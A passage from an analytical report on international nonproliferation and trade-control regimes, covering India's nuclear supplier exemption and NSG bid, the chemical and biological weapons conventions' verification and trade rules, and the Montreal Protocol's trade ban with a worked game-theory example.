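Supporters of the exemption point to the additional inspections. The American government estimated, in a summary reproduced in Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, that India's steps would bring more than 65 per cent of its reactors under safeguards. India's plan put 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors on the civilian list. Six of those were already under safeguards or would have been under their supply contracts, so the plan added eight. India also promised to control its nuclear exports to the NSG's standard, which may matter more, since a country with its industrial skills could have become an alternative supplier.

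Critics reply that imported fuel could help India make more bombs. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 350, leaving 50 for weapons. If it imports those 350 tonnes instead, it can use all 400 of its own for weapons, eight times as much as before, even if inspectors account for every imported tonne.

How far India has done this is uncertain, because a weapons programme also needs reactors to make plutonium and plants to separate it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025. Pakistan had no exemption, but its arsenal grew about as fast over the same period, from about 60 warheads to 170. Imported uranium was therefore probably not the main reason for India's increase, although it may have made it easier.

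The exemption also weakened the principle behind the 1992 rule. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa had accepted full-scope safeguards, while India obtained fuel and the right to buy reactors without doing so. India's value as a partner against China probably mattered more than the size of its market. France and Russia wanted to sell to India, but the United States led the effort to secure the exemption, and its companies have yet to build a reactor there under the deal. A smaller or less strategically useful country could not expect the same treatment.

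No party has left the NPT since 2008 to seek terms like India's, although some feared that many would. The exception mainly damaged the suppliers' authority. The United States found it harder to object to China's sales to Pakistan after arranging an exception for its own partner.

### The blocked application

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. The members discussed India's case in Seoul that June but did not agree to admit it. *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, a paper from the Indian think tank CAPSS, names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and China as the main obstacles to India's admission. Their central objection is that India is outside the NPT. China also argues that if the group considers India, it should consider other applicants outside the treaty, such as Pakistan.

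Accounts of the bid's status differ. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both countries' applications were "denied each time". India's Department of Atomic Energy says in *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025), a written answer to parliament, that the application remains under consideration. It says no member explicitly opposes India, but some have raised procedural objections. Both accounts may describe the same events, because a group that works by consensus can put off a decision indefinitely without rejecting the applicant.

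India joined the other three supplier groups between 2016 and 2018. The four European states that CAPSS names belong to all three and let India in, while China belongs to none. This suggests that China is the main obstacle in the NSG, although the European governments may care more about the NPT in a group that deals with nuclear trade.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that India wants to join the group to gain access to nuclear materials. This motive can explain only a small part of the bid, since the exemption already lets India buy uranium. Membership would give India status and a veto over any further rule like the 2011 one. India could also use its veto to keep Pakistan out, so China and Pakistan have a strong reason to insist that the two applications proceed together.

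India was still outside the group in June 2026. That month, Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026). The NSG has admitted no new member since Serbia in 2013. The chair's statement of July 2025, in *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) from South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO), does not mention India's application, and neither does Tropepi's statement of May 2026. India told its parliament in 2025 that it did not plan to sign the NPT to join. Unless that changes, India can join only if China drops its objection or the members agree on terms for states outside the treaty, which Pakistan could then also try to meet.

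## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspection and trade penalties, one with neither

The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the nuclear suppliers made a further exception for India. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention require every party to give up the weapons they cover. The chemical treaty, in force since 1997, has inspectors and a trade ban against non-members to enforce this, while the biological treaty, in force since 1975, has neither.

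Nearly every state belongs to both treaties. The chemical treaty still had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and the biological treaty had 189, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). A treaty evidently does not need a trade ban to gain wide membership, at least when it requires as little of its members as the biological one does.

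### What companies must declare

Chemical weapons are hard to ban by naming substances, because some of those substances also have peaceful uses. Chlorine, which the Syrian air force dropped on towns, also disinfects drinking water. The convention therefore bans any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount that fits that purpose. This definition, summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

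Inspectors cannot monitor every chemical, so the treaty lists the most important ones in three schedules. The schedules rank chemicals by their danger and by how much industry needs them, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by Rautenbach and Kumar, two officials of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| Schedule | Examples | A site must declare above | Routine inspection above |
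|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Generally 100 g a year | Every declared facility |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardants) | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. The thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals apply to sites that produce, process or consume them, while those for Schedule 3 apply only to production. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also be declared, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

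Thiodiglycol, for example, is both a dyeing chemical and a precursor of mustard gas. A textile works that uses 4 tonnes a year must declare this but is not routinely inspected, while one that uses 12 tonnes can be. Using less for one year would not exempt the larger user from inspection, because the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VII* takes account of the previous three years and the plans for the next one.

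A Schedule 2 declaration gives the site's owner and address, the capacity of each plant, the amounts made, used and traded, and the purpose. Other parties can get the names, addresses, main activities and chemicals from the OPCW on request, but not the plants' capacities or current output, which would be more useful to a competitor.

### Routine inspections and company secrets

The OPCW must give a government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site. They can stay for up to 96 hours and make no more than two routine visits a year. They check that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declaration and that nobody has diverted chemicals to weapons. To do this, they read the company's records, follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reaction vessels and take samples.

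Inspections at Schedule 3 sites are rarer. The OPCW chooses these sites at random and gives 120 hours' notice, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The yearly limit on inspections in each country, for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites combined, is three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. If all eight were at different sites, a given plant would have on average an 8 per cent chance of being inspected that year.

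Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their production methods. The treaty therefore provides for "managed access", under which the government and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part X*, a government can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has hidden does not violate the treaty, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

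A government can also limit the analysis of samples to testing for scheduled chemicals and the substances they break down into. The inspectors then learn what they need to know about weapons but little about the company's products. Another method lets the inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings to enter. If they may choose 10 out of 40, they have only a one-in-four chance of entering a single building that hides a weapons plant, but the government cannot know in advance which buildings they will pick.

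The convention's annex on confidential information is as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. OPCW staff can see sensitive data only if they need it for their work, and the director-general can punish leaks. The United States wanted more protection, so the Senate insisted that samples taken in the country stay there, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The treaty gives no such right, and a state hiding weapons could also cite national security to refuse an inspection.

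### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To deal with hidden ones, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. In the supplier groups, by contrast, a single member can block a decision.

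The inspected state still has several days to prepare. The deadlines below run from the inspectors' arrival in the country.

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after | It starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | It accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests another |
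| 36 hours after | The inspectors reach the boundary |
| 108 hours after | The inspectors get inside |

If the OPCW gives the minimum notice, a state can thus have 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and letting inspectors in. In that time it could move documents or small amounts of material, especially before the recording of vehicles begins. It would have more trouble removing a production line or every trace of a chemical, and inspectors waiting outside can test the air, soil and waste water. The deadlines are much shorter at declared facilities.

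No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran for years of violating the treaty but did not request one. After a Russian nerve agent poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in Britain, not to inspect a site in Russia. A government that requests an inspection has to name a place, which may reveal its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim it has been cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The request may also provoke a retaliatory one.

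The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some governments from cheating, but it becomes less credible each time an accusation does not lead to an inspection.

### Trade with outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules get stricter as the chemicals get more dangerous. Parties have never been allowed to transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties. Even for transfers between parties, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance, and the recipient cannot pass the chemical on.

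The treaty allowed a three-year transition for Schedule 2 chemicals. Until 29 April 2000, a state outside the treaty could still buy them if its government certified how they would be used. Since then, parties have been forbidden to sell them to outside states or buy them from those states. The ban on buying matters most to an outside state with a large chemical industry, which loses export customers as well as foreign suppliers.

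Buyers in countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention can still get Schedule 3 chemicals if their government provides a certificate. It must state the quantity, the use and the names and addresses of the users, and promise that the chemicals will not be used for weapons or transferred to another country. Under the American rules in eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*, an exporter without this certificate needs a licence, which the government will generally refuse.

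### The American debate of 1997

The United States signed the convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. A vote planned for September 1996 had been called off when it became clear that the convention might fail. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby and one of the convention's most important supporters, warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports, since Germany, Japan and other parties would eventually have to stop buying their Schedule 2 chemicals.

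The estimate came from an association campaigning for ratification, and opponents called it exaggerated. It amounted to only about 1 per cent of the industry's annual exports of some $60 billion. The actual loss might have been smaller still because, according to Rautenbach and Kumar, the parties decided in May 2000 to exempt consumer goods and products with low concentrations of Schedule 2 chemicals. Nobody could have known in 1997 how much trade this would spare, so the figure is better understood as an estimate of the trade at risk than as a forecast.

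Opponents also argued that big exporters would gain while smaller companies paid for the paperwork and inspections. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had run a pharmaceutical company, made this case to the Senate. Government estimates gave it some support. A law firm's 1997 advice to clients, republished in FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that only about 100 American facilities handled enough Schedule 2 chemicals to need declarations. Some 1,000 companies exceeded the Schedule 3 threshold, and another 3,000 made other organic chemicals covered by the treaty. Most of these companies had duties under the treaty but little or no Schedule 2 trade to protect.

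According to the same advice, the industry's most troubling concerns were foreign inspections and the loss of confidential information. The large companies were willing to accept these risks, which suggests that they took the trade ban seriously. But they would probably have supported ratification without the ban, though perhaps with less energy. Their association had helped negotiate the treaty and had tested inspections at its members' plants, and they had a reputation to protect after Western firms sold Iraq ingredients for the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s.

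The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Many senators had reasons to support it that were unrelated to exports. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same. Ratifying before the treaty took effect also secured American influence over the new organisation, including places for American inspectors. The trade ban gave supporters a well-funded ally and a figure to quote, but there is no way to tell how many votes it changed.

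After the United States ratified the treaty, Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law needed to carry it out, and American companies made their declarations only in 2000. For almost three years, the United States had a party's trading rights while its companies gave the OPCW none of the required information.

### The states still outside

Four UN members remain outside the convention. Israel signed but has not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them probably does them little harm, because these chemicals are not made in large commercial quantities, buyers can often find substitutes, and many finished products containing them are exempt. These countries can still get the more widely used Schedule 3 chemicals with a certificate.

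Israel has a substantial chemical industry but has not joined, despite being subject to the trade ban for more than 26 years. It worries about its neighbours' weapons, while Egypt refuses to join as long as Israel stays outside the NPT. North Korea is widely believed to have a large chemical arsenal. For these three governments, security outweighs the loss of some chemical trade. South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011 and has been at war for much of the time since, probably just lacks the administrative capacity to join.

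American export rules also treat Taiwan, a major chemical producer, as outside the convention. Taiwan cannot escape the ban by joining, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The United States has exempted Taiwan and Israel from one licensing requirement for chemical technology, but not from the ban on the chemicals themselves.

### Parties without laws

A state escapes the trade ban as soon as it joins, whether or not it can control its own companies. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) shows how many parties had, by 31 July 2024, passed the basic laws the treaty requires.

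| National laws | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the basic measures | 128 | 66% |
| Cover some of them | 36 | 19% |
| No legislation | 29 | 15% |

Only 138 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had fully banned the transfers of scheduled chemicals that the treaty prohibits. In the other 55, a trader who resold a controlled chemical to a buyer in a country outside the treaty might not break local law. Many of these countries have little chemical industry, so the danger may be limited, but chemicals can still pass through countries that do not make them.

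Almost every party had designated an office to deal with the OPCW, which is much easier than passing a law and training customs officers. The weakness shows up in the trade figures, where Rautenbach and Kumar describe long-standing mismatches between what exporters and importers declare. If one country declares that it sold 50 tonnes of a chemical and the buyer declares 35, the missing 15 tonnes could have been diverted, but the shipment may also have arrived after New Year or someone may have made a clerical error. The OPCW writes to both governments and asks them to resolve the discrepancy.

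### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus, which killed more than 1,400 civilians according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The United States had threatened to bomb Syria in response, and Russia helped arrange a deal in which President Bashar al-Assad would give up his chemical weapons. Assad therefore joined mainly to avoid an attack, and trade had little to do with his decision.

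Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had shipped them out by June 2014. Doing this during a civil war was a considerable achievement, but the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors kept finding inconsistencies in it, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

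In April 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. In November 2023 they recommended that governments stop selling Syria certain precursors and equipment. Neither measure got Syria to reveal the missing weapons. Progress came only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in.

Syria had declared 26 sites linked to its programme. More than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, on a January 2026 Security Council meeting. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

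The parties had restored Syria's rights by October 2026, and Britain welcomed this in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In November Syria was still asking for a timetable to end the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

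For more than a decade, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not find what was missing. No party asked for a challenge inspection, even though such inspections were meant for cases like this. Assad might well have obstructed one, and the war would have made it dangerous.

Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, accuses Russian forces of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and Russian operatives of poisoning people with nerve agents. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The other parties declined to re-elect it to the Executive Council in 2023, but it remains a party, so the convention's automatic ban on trade with non-parties does not apply to it. South Sudan, a non-party that nobody accuses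 of having chemical weapons, cannot buy a Schedule 2 chemical that the treaty lets Russia buy. Western sanctions on Russia partly correct this, but they are not part of the convention.

### The Australia Group and its critics

Australia convened the first meeting of the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had bought materials for chemical weapons from companies in several countries. Each country had its own export controls, so Iraqi buyers could go wherever the rules were weakest. The group's members therefore agree on common control lists of chemicals, germs and equipment.

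An applicant must be a party in good standing to both conventions. It must also make, export or tranship goods on the lists, control all of them under its own law, enforce those controls with penalties and be able to exchange information in confidence.

The group's lists go beyond the convention's schedules to include chemical plant equipment and chemicals such as hydrogen fluoride, which industry uses to make refrigerants. Members can refuse to sell these goods even to states that belong to the convention. American law has both sets of controls. According to the eCFR, an American company does not need a licence under the convention to sell a Schedule 2 chemical to another party, but it may need one under separate controls on precursors.

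Iran, Cuba and other critics say the Australia Group's export controls discriminate among parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They cite Article XI, in which the parties promise not to restrict trade with one another in chemicals for peaceful purposes. They argue that a state that accepts inspections should not also have to satisfy a separate group of exporting states. In 1992, while governments were completing the treaty, the group's members promised to review their controls with the aim of lifting them for parties that fully complied, but they kept the controls. The US Senate required the president to certify that the convention would not oblige the United States to weaken them.

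The members reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that a licence lets them check a buyer before the goods leave. The example of Syria supports their argument, because it submitted a false declaration while a party to the convention. They also say they refuse few sales. But the exporting government alone decides whether a buyer is complying, and a buyer with a clean inspection record has no right of appeal.

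The controls seem justified for states under serious suspicion, but the critics are right that some parties got less access than the treaty led them to expect. India was once one of those critics but is now a member and helps write the control lists.

### A biological treaty built on trust

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to make or keep biological weapons and not to help anyone else do so. A party that suspects another of breaking this promise can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto.

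Since 1987 the parties have been supposed to submit annual returns, known as confidence-building measures. These list high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programmes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) calls the returns voluntary. The parties did agree at their review conferences to submit them, but the treaty does not mention them, nobody checks their contents, and parties face no penalty for not submitting them. For many years fewer than half the parties sent one, and in recent years about half have.

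The treaty could do little about a determined cheat, as the Soviet Union showed. It was one of the three governments that hold the treaty's official documents, yet it expanded its secret biological weapons programme around the time the treaty came into force. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but had no right to inspect it. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

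Innocent states also have difficulty disproving accusations. In 2022 Russia complained to the UN Security Council about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and asked for an investigation. Only China voted with it. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, widened the charge to more than 300 laboratories around the world, without offering documentary proof. The claim is not credible on the evidence he gave, but there is no standing body of inspectors to visit the laboratories and report what they do.

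### The protocol the United States rejected

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have given the biological treaty an inspection system. States would have declared their biological defence programmes and their most important laboratories and production plants. A new organisation would have made random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations. The negotiators borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, including its rules on managed access.

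In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not save it. It gave three main reasons:

- the visits would not catch a government that was determined to cheat;
- inspectors might expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets;
- the protocol could weaken export controls such as the Australia Group's.

The first objection has a technical basis. A militarily useful chemical weapons programme usually needs tonnes of material, so limits on quantity make sense. A small sample of germs, however, can grow into a large batch within days. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory could destroy the evidence before inspectors arrived. A clean inspection report would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance than it is at a chemical plant.

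Supporters of the protocol, including most US allies in Europe, argued that declarations and visits would make a large secret programme harder to hide, though they did not claim that the protocol would catch every cheat. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at many sites, and inspectors might have noticed that some of its factories were far larger than their civilian work required. They would have been much more likely to miss a small programme.

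The worry about American defence research had a factual basis too. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American projects that included a small germ plant, built from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government maintained that the work was defensive and legal. Declaring it would have shown potential attackers which threats the United States was studying. But the secrecy made the projects look suspicious, since another government could have used the same explanation to hide a weapons programme.

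Pharmaceutical companies were less enthusiastic about the protocol than chemical companies had been about the Chemical Weapons Convention. A new drug can depend on a particular strain of microbe, so a sample could be very valuable to a rival. The draft also had no comparable trade ban to make staying out expensive for them. This may have contributed to the different outcome, but the Bush administration's distrust of the protocol was probably more important. The administration opposed reviving the talks even after anthrax letters killed five Americans that autumn.

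### The talks in 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group held its ninth and second-to-last session in August 2026, leaving five days of negotiation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). It is due to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027.

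The delegates made most progress on a proposed body to follow advances in science, including how often it would report. They still disagreed widely on transfers. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insist on keeping their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons. The dispute over the Australia Group is much the same, except that the biological treaty has no inspection record a buyer could cite as evidence of good faith.

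## The Montreal Protocol: a trade ban against outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty that protects the ozone layer. It matters for technology control because it forbids trade with outsiders in the chemicals it controls, as the Chemical Weapons Convention later did, and researchers have studied its trade ban more closely than any other. Every country had ratified it by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, but researchers disagree about how much the trade ban contributed to this.

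The chemicals are mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards, and halons, which put out fires. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The original treaty required parties to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998. The parties later agreed to a near-complete phase-out, by the end of 1995 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. According to Dugoua (2021), production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

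Article 4 addresses two worries the negotiators had about countries outside the protocol. Because CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, a country might stay out and let others bear the cost of protecting the ozone layer. CFC factories might also move to such a country and sell their output back to the parties.

### What Article 4 forbids

The current text, UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), covers four kinds of trade with non-parties.

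| Type of trade | Rule for the parties |
|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | No imports from January 1990 and no exports from January 1993 |
| Products containing them | No imports of listed products, such as refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners and fire extinguishers |
| Products made with them but not containing them | Parties must decide whether a ban is feasible |
| Technology for producing or using them | Parties discourage exports and give no new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exports that would help production |

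The technology rules exempt equipment that recycles or destroys the chemicals and technology for developing substitutes.

In the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*, the ban on exports to non-parties applied only to developing-country parties. Other parties were subject to an accounting rule, described in the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 countries have not been able to subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-party would have a consumption of 80 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one. To stay within a limit of 80, it would have to give up the sale or supply its own users with 20 tonnes less. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join.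 An amendment agreed in London in 1990 extended the export ban to all parties.

Later amendments added more chemicals, and a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as an outsider for trade in it. In 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 the later Copenhagen amendment. The 2016 Kigali amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses and are powerful greenhouse gases. Its ban on trade with outsiders starts only in 2033, so in late 2026 a country that had not ratified the amendment could still buy hydrofluorocarbons.

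The parties can also exempt a non-party from the ban if they find that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted the data to prove it. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from January 1993 until its ratification took effect. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* offered other non-parties a provisional exemption from the export ban if they reported full compliance, with data, by 31 March 1993.

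Article 4 requires an outsider that wants to trade to disclose its figures as well as follow the rules, whereas an adherent to a supplier group can sometimes get better access without reporting to the members. The outsider therefore takes on most of the obligations of membership without getting a vote or any claim on the treaty's funds. Colombia joined, and UNEP lists about $55 million in support for it from the treaty's fund for developing countries.

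### Goods made with CFCs

The ban in the third row of the table could have affected far more trade than the others, since manufacturers used CFCs to make products as varied as electronics and frozen food. The parties asked a panel of experts whether customs officers could enforce such a ban, and UNEP's *Executive Summary of The 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993) reports the panel's answer.

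The panel found that portable instruments might detect traces of CFCs in a few products. But a circuit board cleaned with CFCs would carry little or no residue, and governments had not agreed how much residue would prove that a product was "made with" them. Some tests would destroy the product. Inspectors could visit the factories instead, but only if the exporting companies and their governments cooperated, and these governments would be outside the treaty. Customs officers would not know which products to test, because almost any product might contain a part made with CFCs.

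The ban would also have come too late. The panel calculated that the ban could not take effect until after developed countries had stopped producing CFCs, and nearly every major manufacturing country had already joined the Protocol. In 1993, the parties concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to keep reviewing the question.

For six years, however, exporters had not known how the parties would decide. A government with a large electronics industry had to consider that it might lose its main markets, even though nobody had worked out how to enforce the ban.

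### Delay and money for developing countries

The treaty gave developing countries ten more years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year. These countries did not have to freeze CFC consumption until 1999. Developed countries could exceed their own production limits somewhat to supply them, so that the developing countries would not need to build new factories.

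This was not enough for India and China, which had almost 40 per cent of the world's people and expected many more of them to buy refrigerators. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Both governments made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

At the London meeting in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to work without CFCs, for example, the fund can cover the extra expense. Developed countries set aside $160 million for the first three years and a further $80 million for the accession of India and China. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote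 needs a two-thirds majority in each group. By 1997 the World Bank, one of the agencies that carry out the projects, was using $250 million to eliminate just over 50,000 tonnes of the chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, at a little under $5 per kilogram.

The ten-year delay for developing countries caused problems. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons fell by 88 per cent in the European Union but almost doubled in China and almost tripled in India. Smugglers could disguise new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal to trade, and the OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, describes the delay as a source of instability. A developing country could enjoy the benefits of membership first and reconsider when its own limits began. None has withdrawn, perhaps because a country leaving at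 that point would have had almost nobody left to trade with.

### Annual reports and Russia's breach

Each year, every party must report its production, imports and exports of each controlled chemical to the treaty's secretariat. These declarations contain national totals, which reveal much less about individual companies than the chemical weapons declarations do. But many governments were slow to send them. By August 1997, only 113 of 161 parties had reported their figures for 1995, and 43 for 1996. That September the parties agreed to require a licence for every import and export of the chemicals, which would let exporting and importing countries compare their records.

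The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising for several years, although no country had declared new production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Few other technologies leave evidence that people in other countries can collect so easily.

Russia was the most serious early case of non-compliance. It had cut its consumption by 75 per cent between 1986 and 1993, but it was still producing CFCs in 1996, after the deadline for developed countries. Like several other former communist states, it reported its own difficulties. A committee of ten parties examined the case and made recommendations, but only the full meeting could act on them.

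The parties mainly offered help. Russia did not count as a developing country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The parties instead supported its requests to the Global Environment Facility, another international fund. In July 1996 Russia restricted its exports of the chemicals to developing-country parties and members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000 with money from foreign donors.

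The treaty was therefore gentler with a member that broke the rules than with a country that had never joined. The officials who designed the procedure feared that a party facing something like a trial would become defensive and that the ozone layer would suffer. They also knew that governments often miss targets for lack of money or administrative capacity. This approach suited Russia, whose problem was largely economic, but would be less suitable for a government that was hiding its production.

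### Barrett's tipping point

The first section treated the values of joining and staying out as fixed. The economist Scott Barrett argues that a trade ban makes them depend on how many other states have joined. Without enforcement, states have little reason to contribute to a benefit that they will enjoy anyway. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) finds, in a formal model, that a self-enforcing agreement can sustain full cooperation only among a "small" number of states. Depending on the problem, three states may be too many or 200 may count as small.

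Suppose there are ten identical states. Each gains 1 for every state that gives up CFCs, including itself, and loses 5 if it gives them up. If all ten do so, each gains 10 and loses 5. But a state's own decision to give them up gains it only 1 and loses it 5, leaving it 4 worse off whatever the others do. Without a trade ban, no state has a reason to join.

Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 1, and that parties may trade only with parties. If *m* states have already joined, a newcomer trades with those *m* states and bears the net loss of 4. If it stays out, it trades with the other 9 − *m* outsiders. It gains by joining if

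*m* − 4 > 9 − *m*,

which is true when *m* is at least 7.

| States already in | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 |

(The table leaves out the benefit of other states' cuts, which a state receives either way.)

The tipping point is seven members, after which each new member makes staying out less attractive until all ten states have joined. With fewer than seven, the same ban discourages states from joining because most of their trading partners are outside. A group of seven is still not quite stable, because each member has only six fellow members and would gain by leaving before an eighth state joined, after which no member would want to leave.

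A treaty can avoid part of this problem by not binding anyone until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The early members included all the major producers, so outsiders lost access to most of the world's supply almost at once.

Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. When seven states in the example stop trading with the other three, each member loses trade worth 3. In a later article on climate treaties, Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal ban was more credible because it covered a limited range of goods and benefited members by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. Even so, in January 2024 Barrett and several co-authors called for narrow, binding climate agreements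 on the Montreal model, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*.

### Testing the argument on ratifications

Ratifications sped up, which is consistent with the argument. The protocol had 46 countries at first, according to the Climate Leadership Council, and 150 by the end of October 1995, according to IAIA, an association for impact assessment. By 1997, the 24 states still outside had a combined population of only about 120 million, and most were newly formed or at war.

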